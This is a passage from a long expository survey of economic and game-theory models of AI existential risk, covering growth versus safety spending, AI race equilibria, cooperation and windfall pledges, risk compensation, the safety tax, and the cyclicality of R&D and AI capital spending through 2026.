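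Curvature in the utility function leads to caution in both models because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption and could lose their lives. But Jones's planner reduces the danger by stopping. Going more slowly would not help because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, each advance in his model carries the same danger however quickly it comes.

Results about pausing can also be fragile. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that adds a choice of pauses to Jones's model, was corrected in August 2025 because a coding error had made the program stop at local optima. With the error fixed, some pause is optimal in certain cases.

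Jones (2025) later calculated, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, that spending 5% of GDP annually on making AI safer could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. American policymakers value a life at about \$10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth \$100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The 5% figure assumes that the danger is spread over twenty years. Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

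In most of the scenarios Jones considers with his full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if people place no value on future generations. The baseline figure is above 8%, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture on this literature. Klement's investment newsletter, *Preventing the Terminator Scenario*, reports 5.9% if the spending removes only a fifth of the danger instead of half, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

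Actual spending is far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about \$100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or about one ten-thousandth of 1% of its output. They think this greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and many measures that also prevent smaller disasters. Even a hundred times as much spending would be only about a hundredth of 1% of output.

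Money may not buy much safety at first if few people know how to do the research. In a 2016 growth model by Jones, inventors can work on either ordinary technology or safety technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that growth isn't harmful in that model but competes with safety for the resources that go into innovation. The mix of research therefore matters even in a world with a perfectly sensible planner.

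### What happens when nobody is in charge

All of these results assume that somebody can set safety spending for everyone. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a post about Jones's paper, also assumes a collective decision on AI, which it calls "a big if!"

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth raises the total risk because safety does not respond to it. The yearly risk is $A_t x_t$, where $A_t$ is technology and $x_t$ now represents policies and tools that make the world safer on a fixed timetable, with $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. This is close to Yudkowsky's fear about serial work, since growth brings the danger forward but not the protection.

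Safety could instead respond only weakly to growth. Protection against extinction is a public good, so if one country pays for it, every country benefits. The Australian Treasury lecture argues that governments therefore hope others will pay, and that companies invest too much in capability because they keep the profits but bear little of the danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations allow a rough estimate for a case they do not work out, in which ten equal countries each count only their own people's welfare when deciding how much to spend on safety. Each country therefore ignores nine tenths of the benefit of its spending. With the parameters from their numerical example, countries start spending on safety about 80 years later than a single planner would. The yearly risk peaks at about 0.9% instead of 0.18%, and the chance of survival falls from 65% to roughly 10%.

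Growth still helps in this uncoordinated world, because every country eventually becomes rich enough to pay for its own safety, but it helps very little. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.1 points, and getting back to 65% would take a jump of roughly four centuries. Ten identical countries are a crude model of world politics, but the gap is so large that coordination would probably remain the stronger influence under many more realistic assumptions. In this sense, the economic model most favourable to growth supports Epiphany's emphasis on people.

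*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft with two models of AI races, reaches a similar result. If racing increases consumption, the racers eventually become rich enough to stop, but the outcome is often still worse than it could be. Carl Shulman made a more serious objection in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, arguing that fear of being conquered can make countries spend on war and dangerous technology however much they already consume. If he is right, wealth might never lead to restraint, because a rich country has as much reason as a poor one to fear losing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that companies in a large enough market race even when winning has negative expected value.

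Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this criticism, writing that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of growth, but only if the failure were severe and lasting. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, which suggests that current policy fails at least somewhat. How long it will keep failing depends on politics and can't be inferred from the curvature of utility.

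Someone with the power to stop AI may not choose well either. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that AI might make much poorer by taking away its share of income, a loss the household cannot insure against. If the household is risk-averse enough, it vetoes AI development even when society as a whole would gain. The danger in this model is poverty rather than extinction, but the example shows that risk aversion can produce too much caution when the person deciding bears an outsized share of the loss.

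### One dangerous transition or many dangerous years

The objection most relevant to AI is about the kind of risk. The main model contains only what Bostrom called state risk. To include his step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "transition risk", they let the yearly risk also depend on the speed of progress, $\dot A$:

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta A_t^{\alpha}\,\dot A_t^{\,\zeta}\,x_t^{\beta}$$

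Without any safety policy, the effect of faster technological development on total risk depends on $\zeta$. If $\zeta = 1$, developing a technology twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If $\zeta$ is above 1, faster development increases the total risk. This could happen if people need time to learn from one experiment before they begin the next.

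With a planner, the threshold for a brief burst of growth stays at 1 until the planner starts buying safety, then rises to $1 + \beta/(\gamma-1)$, which is 3 when $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 2$. The higher threshold depends partly on the convenient assumption that one sacrifice protects against all the experiments going on at the time. That makes sense for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

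Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of their December 2025 revision that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, quotes a more cautious passage from the revision. If risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk, so there can be a best speed beyond which growth does harm. 2PM concludes that people should outrun risk, which goes well beyond the passage it quotes.

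In 2019, the commenter riceissa raised the same problem in the forum discussion of an earlier version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. Riceissa asked why many of its graphs covered hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over something like 20 to 100. The same question applies to the 2024 numbers. Long after the peak, the yearly risk takes about 170 years to halve, and more than nine tenths of the total danger comes after the peak. The risk is spread over a much longer period than someone would expect if they foresaw one decisive transition within a few decades.

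riceissa also imagined growth stopping for 1,000 years. In the model the danger keeps accumulating, but riceissa thought it should first drop to almost nothing, since nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. A defender can reply that much of the present danger comes from weapons that already exist, so stopping growth would remove little of today's yearly risk. This is plausible for nuclear war. It is less persuasive for AI systems that nobody has built yet, because most of that danger lies in the future and people could avoid it by not building them.

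A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argued that if the world is at a low level of risk with a very high peak ahead, stagnation might be better than crossing that peak. If the crossing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a stagnant world with a 0.1% annual risk would take almost 1,400 years to accumulate the same risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are still right that permanent stagnation is eventually fatal, but stagnation could be the better choice for a very long time, which people could use to make the crossing safer.

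Other criticisms applied mainly to Aschenbrenner's earlier model, in which risk depended on how much people produced for consumption and for safety. *Summary: High risk, low reward* reports philosopher David Thorstad's objection that technology, rather than consumption, plausibly drives the worst risks. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology directly, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of the earlier version, found its conclusions "not very robust" because other reasonable risk formulas lead to different ones. The later results on $\zeta$ show that the conclusions still depend on the choice of formula.

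### Models of a transition lasting months

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the kind of transition that the forum critics had in mind, in which a company goes from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Gan sets the total risk at 75%, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. This figure is a judgment used as an input, so the model's results are not evidence for it.

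An AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. If it slows down, the same advances are spread over more months, which adds danger from the systems already in use and leaves each advance as dangerous as before. Delay alone therefore increases the total danger, and it helps only if safety researchers use the time to learn something that protects against later systems.

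Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep monthly risk under a ceiling of close to 1% and to limit delay to 12 months so that a rival does not take the lead. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, devoting all the company's computing power to it halves the danger every 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months in all, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

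Doing safety research first and following the original development path later can work. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. In one version, the total risk falls to 8%. Customers get no service for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

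Economy-wide growth plays no part in this result. Growth in computing power helps, but only because somebody makes the company wait and puts the extra capacity into safety. The result depends heavily on how productive safety researchers are, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much their work reduces risk.

A short transition can reverse the advice to become rich first and spend on safety later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that the danger ends with the transition, so the later a safety discovery comes, the less danger remains for it to reduce. It also assumes that customers value each extra unit of service equally, however much they already have, which removes the reason richer societies spend more on safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Under these assumptions, and if computing power grows quickly enough, the best ratio of safety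 research to service to customers falls during the transition.

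## Game-theory models of AI races and cooperation

In the ten-country example, each country spent too little on safety because it ignored the benefit to the others. Developers have a further reason to skimp on safety if finishing first is valuable and precautions take time. Each developer's best level of caution then depends on how careful its rivals are, so the problem is one for game theory. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

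### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published a few months after the LessWrong exchange, describes a simple race that many later models build on. In it, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

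Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with $e = 1$ thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter $\mu$ measures how much capability matters relative to caution. If $\mu$ is 1, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the full capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If $\mu$ is 10, it gains only a tenth of that gap.

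The result also depends on what the teams know. With no information, they don't know even their own capability. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $es$ to it. But it would have won one time in $n$ anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the loss balance at

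$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at total safety if this is more than 1. Two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$ each choose $s = 1/2$, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

With private information, each team knows only its own capability $x$ and chooses safety $s = x/(en-e+1)$, again capped at 1. For the same two teams this is $x/2$, so weaker teams take more risk. The stronger team still wins, and its capability averages $2/3$, so its safety averages $1/3$ and the chance of disaster is 67%.

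With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader chooses a safety level of $s = \Delta/e$, up to 1, where $\Delta$ is its capability lead over the second team and $e$ is enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 0.3 chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ to the second team, so it has no reason to cut that far. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to win.

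The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Weight of capability $\mu$ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity ($e$) and a greater weight on capability ($\mu$) both reduce the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, except when information is private and $\mu$ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. For example, with private information, $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 6$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

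The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing. Whether it is then better for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other numbers, and also on the assumption that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that assumption with one that leaves room for luck. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the scores of two states, the first wins with probability

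$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $m$ is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when $m$ is 1 and a 95% chance when $m$ is 6. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners buys little when luck decides most of the result. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, which has high enmity, public information is safer than private information until $m$ reaches about 6. Rivals who learn that they are far apart can relax, while rivals who learn that they are close cut corners, and the second effect dominates only in decisive races.

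The American missile programme of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example was chosen to fit the model and does not test it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to measure.

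### What researchers and money could change

These models weren't built to compare people with the economy, so sorting their parameters this way is an inference. Researchers' goals and friendships most directly affect enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects, and they write that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." Researchers can also limit the number of teams by merging theirs with others or by not leaving to found new ones. They carry information between teams when they publish or change jobs.

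Money affects the number of teams too, since investors can fund new entrants. Either money or a few exceptional researchers can widen or narrow the gap between rivals. Neither has an obvious effect on $\mu$, which Armstrong and colleagues think depends largely on the technology. They do suggest steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks.

Economy-wide growth might not change the risk in this model. If growth doubled every team's capability but precautions set a team back only as far as before, $\mu$ would double, and the risk for two hostile teams with public information would fall from 67% to 42%. If precautions also set a team back twice as far, everything would stay in proportion and the risk would not change. This is another form of Epiphany's point about the pace of research.

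Cheaper computing power can raise or lower the risk of an AI disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. In the model, a more capable system is harder to make safe, and $\theta$ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. If developers double both kinds of spending, they multiply the odds of avoiding a disaster by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well safety and performance respond to computing power. With both at 0.5, the odds fall by 29% if $\theta$ is 2 and rise by 19% if it is 0.5. The equilibrium for identical developers follows the same rule, so cheaper computing makes the world less safe when $\theta$ is above $\alpha/\beta$.

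Giving one developer cheap enough computing power makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. But a small subsidy can do harm. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. They find that subsidising a developer typically helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more so. A donor who funds a slightly more safety-conscious company may therefore make the race more dangerous. These results come from solving the model numerically for chosen values, and nobody knows the real value of $\theta$.

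### A united minority in a dangerous race

Epiphany thought a united tenth of researchers could beat a divided nine tenths. The public-information model can test this if capability is proportional to a group's share of researchers. Suppose that full precautions would reduce progress by as much as 10% of the field could supply, and that enmity is 1. If the majority splits into ten groups of 9%, the united 10% wins, as Epiphany expected. But it leads each rival by only one percentage point, so it can take only a tenth of those precautions without falling behind, and it has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

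If the majority stayed united, it would lead by 80 points and could take every precaution and still win. That comparison is unfair to Epiphany, because the model assumes any team can make its system safe by taking precautions, while Epiphany doubted that the majority was trying to build a friendly AI at all. Even so, a minority that wins narrowly may have to sacrifice safety, which was its reason for wanting to win.

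The minority does better if the majority splits into smaller groups. Against ninety groups of 1% each, it leads by nine points and the risk falls to 10%. It would also be safe against the ten larger groups if full precautions took only 1% of the field's work. The leader's safety in this model depends on its rivals' enmity, or how much they mind losing. If the ten groups had an enmity of 0.2, the minority's narrow lead over them would support a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.1. The minority's good intentions help it here only if they change how rivals feel about its winning.

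Later work gives more reason to worry about fragmentation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. Competitors that fall behind can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), countries choose when to deploy a technology they don't yet fully understand. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits unless it catches up, but a capable and very hostile one may deploy a risky version early because that is its only chance of winning.

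### When cooperation is a stable choice

Developers don't have to accept a bad equilibrium if they can change the game. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when two companies would both choose to develop AI responsibly. Cooperation here doesn't mean giving up competition, only keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development while competing on everything else. With invented numbers, one company's payoffs might be:

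| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 4 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the company gives to its rival being careful. It should be careful if

$$3p + 0(1-p) > 4p + 1(1-p)$$

which is never true. Both companies cut corners and get 1, though they could have had 3. If legal liability or angry customers reduce the 4 to a 2, being careful pays whenever $p$ is above one half. If a company that is careful alone also loses less, so that the 0 becomes 0.5, $p$ only has to be above one third.

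Askell and colleagues call these two changes "low advantage" and "low exposure". Companies are also more likely to cooperate if mutual care is worth more, mutual recklessness is worth less, or they trust one another more. Trust makes no difference in the original table, because a company would do better by cutting corners even if it were certain that its rival would be careful. After the payoffs change, mutual care and mutual recklessness are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Both trust and distrust can also be self-reinforcing.

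A fine and a conscience can both lower a payoff from 4 to 2, which complicates any attempt to separate the influence of people from that of money. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They consider this a worst case rather than a realistic description, since employees often care about the effects of their work. They think other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, avoid a race to the bottom mainly because regulation, liability and market forces make failures costly to the companies responsible. All three may be weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on other people.

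Repeated interaction also helps. Suppose the companies face the original payoffs in every round, and each permanently stops being careful once the other cuts corners. Cheating then gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so both stay careful if the chance of another round is at least one third. This requires them to notice cheating and to survive it, because a catastrophe that ended the game would remove the threat of retaliation.

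Developers could also share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the Armstrong model to a pledge by companies to share extreme profits. Suppose two teams have private information, $\mu = 1$ and an enmity that comes entirely from wanting the money. If each promised the loser a third of the prize, a loser would get half as much as a winner. Enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5, the risk would fall from 67% to 56%, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 17% to 22% of the prize. Such a contract does less to reduce enmity between governments that fear being conquered.

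For countries, Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) proposed a trade modelled on the treaty that limits nuclear weapons. The leader shares other technical discoveries with a laggard, which agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The pact is self-enforcing under some conditions, but Jensen and colleagues note that it works only if the rivals are not too close. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that self-interest alone could lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In the table's terms, someone who expects to lose control of the winning system may already value cutting corners alone at less than 3. The model has only two countries, which make a single yes-or-no choice. It also takes the harm from an unaligned superintelligence as given, so the result might not hold if the countries disagree about how large that harm is.

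*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe actions over at least five rounds. Each unsafe choice increased their own risk of a setback. Their taste for risk did not by itself explain the unsafe choices, which also came from early habits, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind. Because participants risked only their own setbacks, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would endanger everyone else.

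*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play a race of this kind, gives a theoretical benchmark. The unsafe action always wins a single round, but the most successful strategy over a whole race depends on the maximum risk of a setback. When that risk is 10%, the most successful strategy is to act unsafely in every round. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is to start safe and then copy. So people can do better by starting safe when a race is dangerous enough, if they know how dangerous it is.

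### When safety knowledge leads to more risk-taking

A safety breakthrough that every developer can use may not make AI safer, because developers can trade the extra safety for speed. Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring the problem. In everyday life, risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it, as with seatbelts and cycle helmets. Competition makes the effect stronger, since a developer that doesn't take the extra risk may lose to one that does.

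In the Armstrong model, the benefit can vanish completely. The leader in the earlier example has a gap of 0.3, enmity of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.6. If researchers publish a discovery that adds 0.2 to every team's safety without slowing anyone down, the second team can drop 0.2 of the precautions that do slow it down. It is then as safe as it was, but faster, so the leader has to do the same. Both teams end up no safer than before, and the chance of disaster stays at 40%.

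A larger discovery does reduce the danger. Once it adds more than 0.3 to safety, the second team has no precautions of its own left to drop, so any further safety the discovery adds makes disaster less likely. If it adds 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.8. If enmity is 1, the second team takes no precautions to begin with, so even the discovery that adds 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.5.

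Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes the same pattern. The group, which built the app with Trager, points out that safety discoveries may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already going about as fast as they can. Moderately careful companies still have precautions they can drop to go faster. Modeling Cooperation adds that a discovery could raise the total risk under certain assumptions, but considers this highly unlikely in practice. More plausibly, a discovery would do less good than the researchers behind it hoped.

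This example is a problem for the view that more safety talent is enough. The researchers did useful work, but the risk stayed at 40% because the teams had no agreement to keep their old precautions. With such an agreement, the discovery would have cut the risk to 20%.

### The safety tax

Competition does not cancel the benefit of every discovery. Suppose researchers halve the delay that each precaution causes, instead of adding safety for free. The leader in the same race can then choose total safety instead of 0.6. The second team could catch up only by cutting its own safety below 0.4, and it does better by letting the perfectly safe leader win, which is worth 0.5 to it. Whether the benefit lasts depends on whether the discovery reduces the delay from the next precaution, because that is the one a hurried developer might skip.

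The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost or delay of building a system safely. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept this tax, by persuading them or helping them coordinate, and reducing it. Roughly, coordination gets developers to accept the tax, and safety talent reduces it.

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes how the safety tax could change as a technology grows more powerful. The tax is the investment in safety that a given level of capability requires, relative to the investment in capability. In these terms, Wei Dai's friendly AI needed a tax of 200%, and the world was investing 10%. Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the tax's peak matters most for coordination. If the tax never exceeds 0.1%, people should find it fairly easy to invest enough in safety, but a peak of a thousand times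 the capability investment would take very serious coordination. The tax is also harder to meet if it rises suddenly, lasts a long time or settles at a high level.

Extra talent most clearly lowers the tax for what he calls once-and-done problems. Once someone invents fire-resistant materials, builders can use them in every building, including ones much larger than the inventor had in mind. Computer security is more of an ongoing problem, because each new system gives attackers new openings. Extra security staff help, but their salaries are part of the tax, so hiring more of them is often a way of paying it rather than lowering it. Most real problems mix the two types. Even error-correcting codes, which solve the problem of noisy signals, reduce efficiency slightly every time they are used.

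Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax, the extra effort needed to make AI safe, to be highest when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. A solution found before then lowers that peak for all developers, including those who would never have made the full effort, but one found afterwards may come too late. A sudden jump in capability could also leave a short period in which almost all extra work needs to go into safety. Because a field can't train thousands of new researchers in a few months, developers would have to move people from capability research or wait.

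The safety tax may be smaller if it applies only to some tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. If such agents cost ten times as much as ordinary ones and did 1% of the work, total costs would rise by only 9%. Developers could then use them and stay competitive, but only if they can recognise the dangerous tasks in advance and ordinary agents don't use the other 99% to cause harm.

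### Races without a single winner

Most of these models give a large reward to whoever finishes first, but AI development may not work like that. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer regulation, and that these advantages often outweigh those of coming first. The race may also never end, with companies competing to stay a little ahead of one another, unless progress is so sudden or so fast that one system effectively ends the competition.

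If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, enmity in the Armstrong model is close to zero and developers have little reason to cut corners on safety. A race without an end also gives them more chances to reward restraint and punish cheating, though it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that share the danger of a disaster as they advance towards a rising safety threshold. The companies can race perpetually if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back together.

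With more winners, more developers can also cause a disaster. If five companies each run systems with an independent 5% chance of causing one, the total chance is about 23%. Each company also has less reason to be careful, since its own precautions can't protect it from the others. Emery-Xu and colleagues find this when they count the loser's safety as well as the winner's. In the two-team race with no information, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, giving both teams equal weight lowers the safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. So when a race can have more than one winner, developers have less motive to rush, but the careful ones depend even more on the careless ones.

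## Statistics on money, computing power and the business cycle

Most of the arguments so far assume that a richer economy produces more AI research. Economists have studied the closest thing they can measure, whether companies spend more on research and development (R&D) in booms than in recessions. Spending that rises and falls with the economy is called procyclical, and spending that moves the other way is called countercyclical.

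### Research in booms and recessions

Total R&D spending in the United States and other large rich economies tends to grow faster when GDP does. *On the Cyclicality of R&D* (Ouyang, 2007) found the same pattern in 20 American manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1998, although R&D responded unevenly to changes in demand. There is a good reason to expect the opposite, since R&D's main input is skilled people's time, which is worth less in production when customers are buying less. A company could move its engineers from the factory to the laboratory until sales recovered.

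Economists disagree about why R&D falls in recessions. *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (Barlevy, 2007) attributes this to short-sightedness. Inventors profit most from a new product before rivals learn from it, so they prefer to innovate while customers have money to spend, even when society would do better if they waited for a recession. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) attributes it to limits on borrowing. In data on 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004, R&D was countercyclical at firms that could borrow freely and became procyclical as credit tightened. The shift appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets. The firms with the tightest credit cut R&D sharply in recessions and raised it by less in upturns.

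The two accounts conflict over firms with plenty of money. Barlevy's working paper *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (2004) reports that R&D is procyclical even at firms that don't appear short of finance. van Giersbergen, van Garderen and Bun (2018) questioned the analysis in the 2007 paper and in a later test of its theory by Fabrizio and Tsolmon. That test had found R&D to be more procyclical in industries where products go out of date quickly and patents give little protection. Both conditions hold in AI, so on either account AI research should be more exposed to a recession than most research.

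Even so, this exposure may have little effect. If AI spending fell by 3% for every 1% fall in GDP (an invented figure), a severe recession that shrank the economy by 3% would cut AI spending by 9%. If that spending otherwise doubled every year, the recession would set it back by about seven weeks.

### Thirteen years of modest growth

Since Yudkowsky asked his question in 2013, rich countries' economies have grown by about 1.8% a year on average, which is closer to his 1% world than to his 4% world. Over roughly the same period, the computing power used to train the largest AI models grew about fourfold a year. At these rates, over thirteen years an economy grows by about a quarter and computing power increases about 67 million times.

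At 4% growth, the rich countries would have ended up about a third richer than they did. If that had given AI developers a third more computing power, they would have been about ten weeks ahead, at the rate computing power actually grew. This is a rough calculation, since a richer world might have put a larger share of its income into AI. But it supports Kawoomba's point in the 2013 discussion that AI research is too small a part of the economy for us to learn much about it from GDP.

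The funding cuts known as "AI winters" also seem to have depended more on funders' opinion of AI than on how much money they had. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of the field for Britain's Science Research Council, and most public support for British AI research then ended. The British economy grew by more than 6% that year. In the late 1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut AI projects whose results had disappointed it, while the American economy was growing by more than 3% a year. DARPA's cuts in the mid-1970s are harder to interpret because they overlapped with a recession, though disappointment played a part in those too.

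### AI capital spending in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 spending on AI had become substantial. Forecasters count different companies, and some include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, but they all expect spending to rise. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that capital spending at nine large cloud companies will rise by 106% in 2026, which implies about \$465 billion in 2025. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) gives estimates from the credit-rating agency Moody's, and Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* gives estimates from the bank UBS.

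| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | \$957 billion | Over \$1.5 trillion |
| Moody's | Five American cloud companies and CoreWeave | Over \$800 billion | Possibly over \$1 trillion |
| UBS | AI capital spending as a whole | \$1 trillion | \$1.4 trillion |

Growth in spending overstates growth in computing power when prices are rising. Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects spending on AI servers to grow by 81% in 2027, partly because memory chips have become more expensive. If servers cost 20% more for the same performance, an 81% increase in spending buys only about 51% more computing power.

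The companies have also begun to spend more than they earn. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent \$230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from \$105.8 billion a year earlier. This was \$31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft brought in enough to cover its own spending. In the French study's terms, AI has moved from firms that hardly needed to borrow towards firms that do, which should make it more sensitive to the business cycle than it was in 2013.

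Higher interest rates are the most obvious way the wider economy could slow AI down. American inflation was 3.8% in October 2026. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had raised rates in September for the first time in more than three years, and investors expected another rise in December. Estrada (2026), in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's warning to AI investors*, reports Warsh's view that the AI boom is not immune to higher borrowing costs. According to El Cronista's *Kevin Warsh y el fantasma de 2018* (2026), he also thought that rates had been affecting technology companies since early September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers'*, argues the opposite, that the Fed is raising rates during a boom it can't cool.

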